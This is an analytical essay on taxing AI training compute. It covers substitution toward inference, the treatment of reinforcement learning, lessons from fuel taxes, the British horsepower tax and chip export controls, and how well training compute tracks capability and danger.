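T = 1 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.71 and I = √2 ≈ 1.41

Taxed compute falls by 29%, but total compute rises by 6%, from 2 to 2.12. As in the earlier example, the developer's cost rises by 41%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other exchange rates. At a rate of 1.4, for example, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 takes 10^1.4, or about 25, times as much inference compute. The rate of 0.66 corresponds to the 4.5-fold figure above, and the rate of 2 corresponds to repeated sampling with a checker that uses little compute.

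| Exchange rate | Training compute | Inference compute | Total compute | Cost with tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | −34% | +32% | +6% | +32% |
| 1 | −29% | +41% | +6% | +41% |
| 1.4 | −25% | +50% | +6% | +50% |
| 2 | −21% | +59% | +6% | +59% |

Across this range, the levy cuts training compute by a fifth to a third but slightly increases total compute. It would therefore increase electricity use, even if the government meant to reduce it.

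The example treats all tasks alike, but a developer can choose which tasks get more inference compute. If it halves its training compute and doubles inference compute on only the most important 1% of tasks, those tasks keep their old quality and total inference compute rises by 1%. Including the tax, the developer spends 2.01, almost exactly what it spent before the tax. Its other customers get worse answers. A developer that mainly wants its model for a few valuable jobs could therefore avoid most of the tax's effect on those jobs at little cost.

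Developers could also return to training larger models on less text, which would save taxed FLOP without any new invention. Many now train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal under the Chinchilla rule, because a small model is cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking relative to the Chinchilla size by about 42% a year. Training small models this way uses extra training compute to reduce inference compute, so a levy on training would make it less attractive.

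Heavy use of repeated sampling has the opposite effect. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, calculated the best model size for a fixed training budget when the developer plans to sample many answers. Small models trained for much longer performed better, because each sample takes less compute and the developer can draw more of them. Their models all had fewer than 1 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

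### Where the exchange breaks down

In practice, the gains from more inference level off, although the formula T × I implies that enough inference can make up for any cut in training. Wang and colleagues found that 50 separate agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 agents did. On one task, doubling an agent's working time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7.

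Even before performance plateaus, each further gain gets more expensive. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Ten more points might therefore cost an extra thousand dollars early on and an extra million later.

Ord suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference. At Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate, the jump would take about 16,000 times as much, a similar amount. But in every release period he examined, performance levelled off as inference increased, so a developer probably couldn't put that much to use. On most of the tests he examined, though, newer models could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising.

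Delay is another limit. At 50 tokens a second, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take nearly seven minutes, which is too slow for a conversation but fine for an overnight research job. Splitting the work among agents can shorten the wait. In experiments by Zarov and colleagues, organisations of agents took about a third of the time to match the average scores of one agent thinking for longer. A single agent using the same number of tokens achieved about four fifths of the organisations' improvement in scores, so most of the improvement came from the additional tokens rather than teamwork.

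Finally, some tasks have a p of 0, so the model will fail however many attempts it makes. Other uses of inference may still help. On the proof task, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, while the best of ten teams scored 54.8. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that no amount of inference achieved before, largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. A levy that covers reinforcement learning would therefore tax part of what makes untaxed inference useful.

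It is hard to predict how much reinforcement learning a developer would give up. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. At that rate, even a small tax would shift many decisions towards inference. Epoch AI doubts the figure because it relies largely on slopes read from an OpenAI chart with no numbers on its compute axis, and because training methods have probably improved since.

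Inference is also getting cheaper. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At that pace, within about two or three months, the 41% increase in inference from the example would leave the total cost no higher than before. But costs would fall without the levy too, and part of the fall comes from better training, which the levy would slow.

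### Inference during training

All of this assumes that a tax authority can tell training from use. Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, where a developer uses extra compute on a customer's request, from inference during training, where it uses extra compute to get better output from a model and then trains a model on the results. The chips perform the same inference operations in both cases, but only the second leads to a change in a model's weights.

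Reinforcement learning already includes ordinary inference, which the model uses to generate its attempts at a task, called rollouts. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If the developer trains once on everything the model writes, generation takes a quarter of the total compute. If the model generates 100 solutions of equal length and the developer trains only on the best one, generation takes 200 FLOP per parameter for every 6 used for training, or 97% of the total.

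Rollouts can look exactly like commercial use. Zarov and colleagues trained a model by having copies of it form small organisations, each with a chief executive and up to eight specialists that shared files and messages. Some rollouts lasted more than five hours, and the training software rewarded all the copies together for the final result. The same arrangement could do paid work for a customer without any change to its computation.

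These methods account for a growing part of training. Ord reports that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. Developers also run separate reward models to judge the attempts. Epoch AI points out that rules based on training compute usually leave out the work of building these reward models.

A developer can also repeat the cycle by giving a model extra inference so that it produces better answers than usual, training a new model to give those answers directly, and then starting again from the new model. This is called iterated distillation and amplification. DeepMind used it to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of possible continuations before each move. It then learned to predict the moves that the search had chosen. After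 40 days it had a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Even without search, it played at a professional level (3,055).

Go is an unusually favourable case because it has clear rules and a definite winner. Ord wrote in October 2025 that he had not seen any company make the full cycle work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the preconditions are in place, because companies are building models that are cheap to run and the price of good reasoning data is falling fast, but public data cannot show whether anyone is doing it.

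The amount a developer owes under a levy depends heavily on which part of the cycle counts as training. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and its developer trains it on the best 1% of them. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training on the selected ones takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. At the hypothetical rate of one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the developer owes $60,000 if the levy covers only the computation that updates the weights, and $2.06 million if it also covers generating the tokens.

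Rules have differed on whether generating synthetic data counts as training compute. Inference during training counts towards the EU AI Act's compute threshold, according to Ord, and Epoch AI says that this includes generating synthetic data. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, did not count synthetic data. The EU approach closes the larger gap, but it relies on knowing why the developer ran the model.

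When a model generates text, the developer sometimes does not know whether that text will later become training data. If the 10 trillion tokens were answers to paying customers, generating them was ordinary use, but six months later the developer might train on the best answers if its contracts allow it. Taxing all the original inference would charge for work that customers wanted anyway, but exempting it would reward companies for collecting training data through a commercial service, which large companies with many customers could do most easily.

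Test-time training adjusts a model's weights while the model works on a particular problem, so a single request includes both inference and training. A tax on every weight change would also apply to everyday use, but exempting changes made during use would encourage developers to do more of their training then.

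## Evidence from fuel taxes and chip export controls

No company has yet had to pay a tax on training compute, but many have faced higher prices or shortages of other inputs. Economists have measured how inventors responded to higher fuel prices, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The chip controls are much closer to AI, but their effects are harder to determine, and the fuel studies have better data.

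### Energy prices and patents

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, compared US energy patents with energy prices from 1970 to 1994, including the oil crises of the 1970s. He measured energy patents as a share of all successful domestic applications so that overall changes in patenting would not affect the result. He also used citations between patents to estimate how much useful knowledge inventors could build on.

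A later summary, *Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003), gives the long-run elasticity as 0.354, which means that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raises the share of energy patents by about 3.4%. More than half of the effect occurs within five years. Patenting responded much faster in some fields, such as solar energy, where patents rose from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975.

If the same elasticity held for a doubling of the price, the share would rise by 28%. In the cost model described earlier, a 100% tax on training compute raises research by 41% at a developer that keeps its capability target. Patents and research spending are different, but the comparison suggests the model may overstate how much a tax would increase research.

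The extra research also did not last. Energy prices peaked in 1981, but patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s. Popp attributes the early peak to diminishing returns. Later inventors were less likely to cite new energy patents, which suggests that those patents were less useful to them. He calculates that new inventions accounted for only about a third of the change in energy use after a price change, and that the rest came from companies switching between inputs with technology they already had.

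Fuel taxes are more like a levy, since governments set them and they differ between countries. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, used those differences to study the car industry. They followed 3,412 patent holders, most of them companies, from 1986 to 2005. They counted only inventions patented in all of the US, Europe and Japan, which leaves out most trivial ones. They calculated a separate fuel price for each company, giving more weight to the countries where it had patented before 1986. A rise in German fuel tax therefore raised the calculated price more for a company with many German patents from before 1986.

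In one study, a 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and about 6% fewer on combustion engines. When the researchers used fuel taxes alone instead of the full price, both effects were less than half as large. Using a different statistical method, they found no reliable effect on patents for the cleaner cars, although they doubt that the method's assumptions suit their data.

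The most relevant result for AI is about patents that help combustion engines burn less fuel. A car maker that improves such an engine uses less of the taxed input without switching to another technology, much as a developer does when it finds a more efficient training method. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with only about 3% more of these patents, and the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Higher fuel prices make an efficient engine more valuable, but they also shrink the market for all combustion engines.

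The strong response to fuel taxes was a move to cars that don't use the taxed fuel. A levy on training compute might similarly push research more towards inference and other untaxed inputs than towards efficient training. The analogy is imperfect, because an electric car needs no petrol at all, whereas every AI model needs some training.

Aghion and colleagues also found that companies tend to keep developing the kinds of technology they have worked on before. A company with a 10% larger stock of combustion-engine patents went on to file about 5% more of them. AI companies with long experience of very large training runs may likewise be slow to look for methods that suit small ones. Once they had switched to such methods, though, they might keep developing them even if the tax were repealed.

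### The British horsepower tax

A fuel tax falls on the fuel itself, while a levy on FLOP would fall on a proxy for danger. Britain's old car tax also used a proxy. From 1921, owners paid £1 a year for each unit of "RAC horsepower", named after the Royal Automobile Club. Nobody had to test the engine, because a formula gave the figure:

RAC horsepower = (bore in inches)² × number of cylinders ÷ 2.5

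The bore is the width of a cylinder. The formula ignores the stroke, the distance the piston travels, although a longer stroke makes the engine larger. This mattered little at first because strokes hardly varied when the formula was new, according to an early engineering paper, *The R.A.C. Rating*. The tax then gave manufacturers a reason to lengthen the stroke.

A four-cylinder engine with a bore of 2.5 inches counted as 10 horsepower whatever its stroke, so its owner owed £10. Commercial Motor reported in 1951 that the average stroke before the war was about 1.44 times the bore in Britain and 1.27 times on the Continent. At the British ratio, the 10-horsepower engine has a capacity of 1,158 cubic centimetres, which is 13% more than the 1,022 it has at the continental ratio, for the same tax.

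The tax partly worked. In *The English Light-Car and Why*, a paper for an American engineering society, discussion participants said that the tax had made cars smaller and that removing it would make them larger again. But the tax also distorted engine design. Motor Sport's *A taxation anomaly which survived the budget* recounts that by 1947 the government accepted that the formula was holding back British engine design, and began taxing new cars by engine capacity instead. Engines with a stroke shorter than the bore soon appeared.

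Popp describes a similar effect in pollution control, where inventors also improved whatever saved their customers money under the rules. Before 1990, US rules required most new coal power plants to install equipment that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Inventors made the equipment cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, since plants gained nothing by exceeding 90%. After Congress replaced this approach with tradable pollution permits, inventors filed fewer patents, but their inventions removed more sulphur.

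### DeepSeek and the chip controls

The US government first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower connections to other chips, for Chinese customers. New rules in October 2023 blocked the H800 too, and rules in December 2024 restricted the fast memory that AI chips need.

That same month, DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model that it said it had trained on 2,048 H800s. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6-FLOP rule.

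V3 also uses multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had introduced in V2 that May. A language model normally stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. Latent attention compresses these results. DeepSeek reported that V2 cost 42.5% less to train than its earlier 67-billion-parameter model, stored 93.3% less of this data and could generate text up to 5.76 times as fast.

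Only some of DeepSeek's techniques would have reduced a levy on training FLOP. Using fewer active parameters would have done so directly, but latent attention mainly saves memory when people use the model. Training V3 largely with 8-bit numbers would not have reduced the levy either. Like the British car makers, DeepSeek economised on what its circumstances made scarce, in its case chips and the connections between them, so a levy on FLOP would have encouraged somewhat different inventions.

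The widely quoted training cost of V3, $5.6 million, is an estimate of the cost of renting chips for 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips. At $30,000 each, the value Bornstein and Bedi give for an H100, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. The US security agencies pointed out that the figure also omits the cost of any distilled data.

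If final training runs took 10% to 23% of DeepSeek's compute spending on research and development, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, that spending would have totaled roughly $25 million to $58 million. This is still small by American standards, but the $5.6 million figure, which covers only final training, greatly overstates the saving.

### How far behind Chinese models are

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so the gap between open and closed models also gives some indication of how far Chinese models trail. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have been an average of 4 months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

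The newest test is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the number of days since a closed model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release. Amazon can buy any chip, yet its American open model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out in December, so limited access to chips is not the only thing that holds a model back.

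The measured gap with the best models depends on the test and the date. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another index at launch, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. By early December it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers cannot practise for. Alibaba said that its Qwen4-Max, launched in November, rivals the best American models, but a company's own claim is weaker evidence than an outside test.

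Moonshot reached this point partly by using more compute. Its flagship Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). According to Kimi's technical blog, K3.1 Pro is the same model with "substantially larger post-training compute". Moonshot improved its training software so that additional reinforcement learning would reliably improve the model, and then did more of it. Chinese developers have become efficient, but they also use more compute whenever they can get it.

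### Did scarcity cause the efficiency?

Bornstein and Bedi argue that chip export controls gave Chinese developers a strong incentive to find efficient methods, and that this "arguably" led DeepSeek to use sparse models and compressed attention. They conclude that much milder incentives could steer AI companies elsewhere towards efficiency.

The timing only partly supports the theory that export controls led to these techniques. Google had published large mixture-of-experts models before the first controls, and the French company Mistral released one in December 2023 without facing a shortage caused by US controls. Latent attention fits the theory better because it appeared after the controls, but saving memory also saves money for any company that serves millions of users. Bornstein and Bedi themselves report that Google, which faced no export controls, cut its emissions per prompt more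 than 30-fold.

Chinese developers also had more chips than one would expect from the rules. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls began, and Chinese companies could legally buy H800s for about a year. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The more chips developers had, the smaller the shortage they had to make up for with better methods.

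Some of the capability may have come from American models through distillation. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) regards K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, because Moonshot improved its model after American companies had tightened their defences. It also cites Moonshot's statement that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. This is good evidence that Chinese models do not depend entirely on distillation, but distillation could still have made a smaller contribution, since Moonshot could have kept data it had collected earlier.

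Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much scarcity might have added. The table shows estimated training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5's compute estimate is speculative.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
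| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 took about a sixteenth as much training compute as GPT-5. By the earlier rule of 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in training compute, V3.2 should have scored about 18 points lower, but it scored only 3.5 points lower. If efficiency grew between 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, the four months between the two releases would account for 3 to 5 points of this 14.5-point gap, leaving about 10 points unexplained.

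But OpenAI achieved something similar without a shortage. Its gpt-oss-120b took about a thirteenth as much compute as GPT-5 and scored 9 points lower, while the same rule predicts a 17-point gap. A company that sets out to build a small model can evidently do much better than the rule predicts, perhaps by distilling its larger models.

The fairest comparison is between gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, which came out within two weeks of each other and used almost the same amount of training compute. Qwen3-235B scored 5 points higher, about the gain expected from doubling training compute. If chip scarcity caused the whole gap, the export controls would have made Alibaba about twice as efficient as OpenAI. However, distillation or closer attention to the tests could explain some or all of the gap, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. The comparison could also understate the effect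 of scarcity, because OpenAI could read DeepSeek's published papers, and any savings that American companies copied from China would not show up in the gap.

A factor of two would offset a halving of training compute. But it came after almost three years of severe restrictions, so it is weak evidence that a mild incentive would achieve the same. With Popp's elasticity, a 10% levy would increase efforts to save compute by only about 3%.

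### Limiting one country and taxing everyone

A tax lets a developer buy as much compute as it is willing to pay for. An export control limits the legal supply no matter how much a developer would pay, so an extra chip can be worth far more to the developer than its list price. A developer under an export control also pays no tax, which leaves it more money for research.

The table uses the earlier cost model to compare a 100% levy with a limit that causes the same cut in training compute. In this example, the developer has a budget of 200, and capability depends on research multiplied by training compute (a = 1 in the model).

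| | No restriction | 100% levy | Limit at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Training compute, before tax | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Tax | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Effective compute | 100 | 50 | 75 |

The tax and the limit both halve the developer's training compute, but under the limit the developer can spend the other half of its training budget on better methods. This recovers half of the lost effective compute, while a taxed developer with the same budget recovers none. Chinese efficiency gains under export controls may therefore be larger than those a tax would produce, at least among companies that cannot raise their spending.

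Another difference works in the opposite direction, because export controls restrict chips for every purpose. A Chinese developer that is short of chips for training is also short of chips for experiments and for serving customers, so it cannot easily make up for a smaller training run with more inference. A levy on training alone would leave developers free to do so, and China's experience provides little evidence of how many would.

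The controls also restrict one country but not its rivals, so Chinese developers can keep learning from American research and models as these advance. Car companies also benefit from having others to learn from. Aghion and colleagues found that they filed 2.7% more clean-car patents when the stock of such inventions around them was 10% larger.

If every developer paid the tax, the leaders would slow down too, and followers would have less to copy. But more companies would look for ways to save compute, including those with the largest research budgets. American developers, who have not had to work with only a tenth of the chips they wanted, might be better at this than the Chinese record suggests.

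## Training compute as a measure of danger

A developer that substitutes successfully pays less tax for an equally capable model. Whether the tax still does any good depends on how closely training compute tracks danger, and on whether that relationship holds once developers have a reason to use less training compute.

### Why regulators count computation

By 2024, both the US and the EU had put training-compute thresholds into AI rules. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for them. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check the total without seeing the model or the data. Training compute also rises with cost, so rules based on it mostly affect rich companies. At the paper's assumed prices, 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million. The hypothetical levy of one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP would add $100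 million, a tax of about 140%.

Compute is also easier to control than the other inputs to AI, because chips can't be copied the way algorithms and datasets can. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says that outsiders can detect large amounts of compute, governments can deny people access to it, and few companies make the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls compute's properties unique among the inputs to AI, but predicts that better hardware and software will erode many controls based on it.

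More training compute lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually makes the model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these three links is imperfect. If the correlation at each link were 0.9, and the errors were unrelated to one another, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.73 (0.9³), and compute would account for only 53% of the variation in risk (0.73²).

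For this reason, Heim and Koessler wanted thresholds to serve only as an initial filter. Regulators would look more closely at models above the threshold and use tests to decide what precautions each one needed. A levy relies much more heavily on compute as a measure of danger. The developer of a harmless model that crosses a threshold has to do some testing, but under a levy it pays the full tax, and no later test corrects the mistake.

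Heim and Koessler also considered compute hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it with the same training method gets a less capable model. They regarded better methods as natural progress rather than evasion. That view is reasonable for a reporting rule, but a levy rewards developers for finding such methods.

### Objections from 2024 and 2025

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluded that thresholds as governments had designed them would probably fail. Small models kept overtaking large ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 easily beat the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. She also argued that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that loose definitions of FLOP leave loopholes. She cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it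 becomes a target. She recommended thresholds that adjust each year and an index that combines several measures of risk.

Her comparisons of model size are weaker evidence than they look, because compute also depends on the amount of training data. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took as much compute as an 80-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion. Heim and Koessler replied that she had neglected how thresholds could serve as a filter. But Goodhart's law is a more serious problem for a levy than for a filter, because a levy gives developers a reason to make any reduction in measured compute, not just one that keeps them below a threshold.

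In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind raised three further objections. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of all training compute, so a simple count worked fairly well. It works less well now for these reasons:

- Some FLOP add much more capability than others. DeepSeek's R1-Zero raised its score on the AIME mathematics competition from 10% to 71% through reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.
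- The usual count misses much of the compute that shapes a model, and not only the compute for teacher and reward models. Moonshot, for example, used models to build entire practice environments for Kimi K2, complete with tools, tasks and marking schemes.
- A model's abilities in use also depend on the software around it. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a model a far better programmer by giving it tools, without any further training.

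According to the paper, governments could still use training compute to identify the models that deserve scrutiny, even if it would not measure how capable each one was. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and regulators can compare it across companies. The paper also predicts that new capabilities will keep appearing where developers use the most compute.

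This defence works less well for a levy than for a filter. A flat rate taxes every FLOP equally, so a developer would give up its least productive FLOP first, and its model's capability would fall by less than you would expect from its tax bill. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a better measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. But as Ord warned in his Forethought essay, any measure that includes inference depends on how people use the model, which regulators can't know when training ends.

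### How well compute predicts capability

Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 10²⁴ FLOP, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 12 percentage points to models' scores on the science test GPQA Diamond. A tenfold increase added about 17 points on a set of hard mathematics problems, though those scores were much more scattered.

A much larger study separates compute from other influences. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

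ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + effect of release period + effect of developer + remainder

A tenfold increase in compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among ten major developers. Much of the rest came from differences between models that neither release date nor developer could explain. Even within a single company, models near the top of the range used compute about 41 times as efficiently as models near the bottom, and 186 times as efficiently on mathematics. Some of this spread may reflect specialisation rather than general ability, but the spread still suggests that developers could cut compute a lot without lowering test scores.

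Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. This figure is not comparable with the 32% because it describes how much of the best models' scores came from scale. The training compute of the top model in their data grew nearly 5,000-fold, which far outweighed other factors. The figure also excludes reasoning models, because the researchers had no data on how much compute those models used to answer questions.

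A levy on final training runs would have charged OpenAI less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is the more capable model. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 because it concentrated on post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. On a scale that combines 38 tests, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09. The difference is about a year of progress, since the frontier was gaining about 0.55 a year on this scale. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total if experiments are counted, so a levy that included them might have charged more for GPT-5.

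More recent evidence supports this. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP (discussed in *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN, 2026, and a reply to that post). The count includes reinforcement learning. That limit is only about one and a half times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. The reply points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

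Compute may be better at predicting the highest score a developer can reach. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 evaluated models to estimate a ceiling for each amount of pre-training compute, below which 98% of models score. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics and 42% on GPQA. On four of six tests, ceilings fitted to one period's models also fit the next period's models well, but the ceiling on mathematics kept rising over time.

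A stable ceiling is encouraging for a levy because a developer that cuts its pre-training compute cannot easily make up the loss through better post-training, though in mathematics it evidently can. The periods that Zhang and colleagues compared ended in March 2025, so they capture little of the later growth in reinforcement learning.

Regulators could instead measure loss, which is a more direct measure of capability than training compute. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed that companies set shared limits for themselves, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But a levy on loss would not account for the reinforcement learning that set o3 apart from GPT-4o.

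### Evidence on dangerous capabilities

Most of these tests measure knowledge, reasoning or mathematics, not the ability to do harm. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in general-purpose models that take a lot of compute to train, because the biggest spenders usually reach any new ability first. As training gets cheaper, developers with less money can then reproduce those capabilities. Their argument is theoretical, although it fits the history of ordinary capabilities.

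Biology models are the clearest exception to the link between training compute and danger. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A tax of one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP would have added $100 to its cost. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons.

Small language models can also do harm. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated the compute needed to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on real cases, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten Nvidia V100s, older chips that cost a few thousand dollars in total on eBay, would be enough for any of them. Puri also examined legitimate jobs, such as predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems, and found that each took more compute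 than any of the campaigns. A threshold low enough to cover the campaigns would therefore cover these jobs too.

Puri measured the compute needed to run models, not to train them, and acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that such small models could carry out the campaigns. The harms are also much smaller than the catastrophes that worry many supporters of a levy. The findings are strong evidence against using compute to measure everyday misuse, but they provide little evidence about whether the largest training runs carry the largest catastrophic risks.

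*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) suggests a way to use compute despite these exceptions. Its system would assess each model on several measures and assign it to the highest tier that any of them indicates. Training compute would set "a floor, not a ceiling", so a very large run would always receive scrutiny, and a small one would too if tests found dangerous abilities. A levy based on compute alone cannot charge more for a small model because it is dangerous.

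### The economics of taxing a stand-in

Economists have studied what happens when a government cannot tax harm directly and has to tax something related to it. In 1973, Peter Diamond, of the Diamond–Mirrlees result, showed how to set a single tax rate when different buyers do different amounts of harm. The best rate is an average of the harm per unit, with more weight on buyers who cut back more when the price rises:

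best rate = (sum of harm per unit × units given up) ÷ (total units given up)

Suppose a small rise in the levy leads a minor developer to give up three units of compute that each cause a harm of 1, and a leading developer to give up one unit that causes a harm of 5. The best rate is the average harm prevented per unit given up, which is (3 × 1 + 1 × 5) ÷ 4, or 2. If the leading developer instead replaces its unit with untaxed inference and stays just as dangerous, giving up that unit prevents no harm, and the best rate falls to 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. Substitution by a dangerous developer therefore weakens the case for a high rate.

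Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, found a simple way to measure how well a tax works when it is based on a stand-in for harm. In their framework, an ideal tax would charge each product for exactly the harm it does, but the government can tax only some trait of the product. For AI, the product would be a model and the trait its training compute. The best available tax is the straight line that best fits harm against compute. The benefit lost is proportional to the sum of the squared errors in the tax, so doubling an error quadruples the loss from it.

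The result is a familiar statistic, R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between harm and the line) ÷ (sum of squared gaps between harm and its average)

Under the right conditions, R² is the share of an ideal tax's benefit that the levy can achieve. The benefit is the improvement over charging every model the same amount, not over having no tax.

Jacobsen and colleagues assume that the tax doesn't change how much harm each product does, that sales respond linearly to price, and that no new technology appears. They also assume that products taxed at the wrong rate are neither more nor less sensitive to price than others, and that customers are not especially likely to switch between products whose taxes are wrong in similar ways.

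They applied the method to cars. A car's lifetime emissions depend on its fuel economy and on how far people drive it, but fuel-economy rules ignore distance. The R² was 0.29, so the rules could achieve only 29% of the possible benefit. Errors in laboratory tests of fuel economy reduced the benefit by less than 5%. This suggests that small mistakes in counting FLOP would harm a levy much less than leaving out something important, such as reinforcement learning or the model's access to tools.

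### When the most dangerous developer substitutes

Suppose developers A, B, C and D use 1, 2, 3 and 4 taxed units of compute per model, and their models cause $1, $2, $3 and $4 of harm. A tax of $1 per unit charges each developer exactly the cost of the harm it causes, so R² is 1.

Now D finds a way to train an equally dangerous model with 2 units. The best-fitting line becomes a flat charge of 0.5 plus 1 for each taxed unit. The four developers would pay 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5, so the errors, charge minus harm, are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The squared errors add up to 3, and the squared gaps between harm and its average of 2.5 add up to 5, so R² is 1 − 3 ÷ 5, or 0.4. D now pays the same as B, although its model does twice as much harm. If the government kept the old levy of 1 per unit, R² would fall to 0.2.

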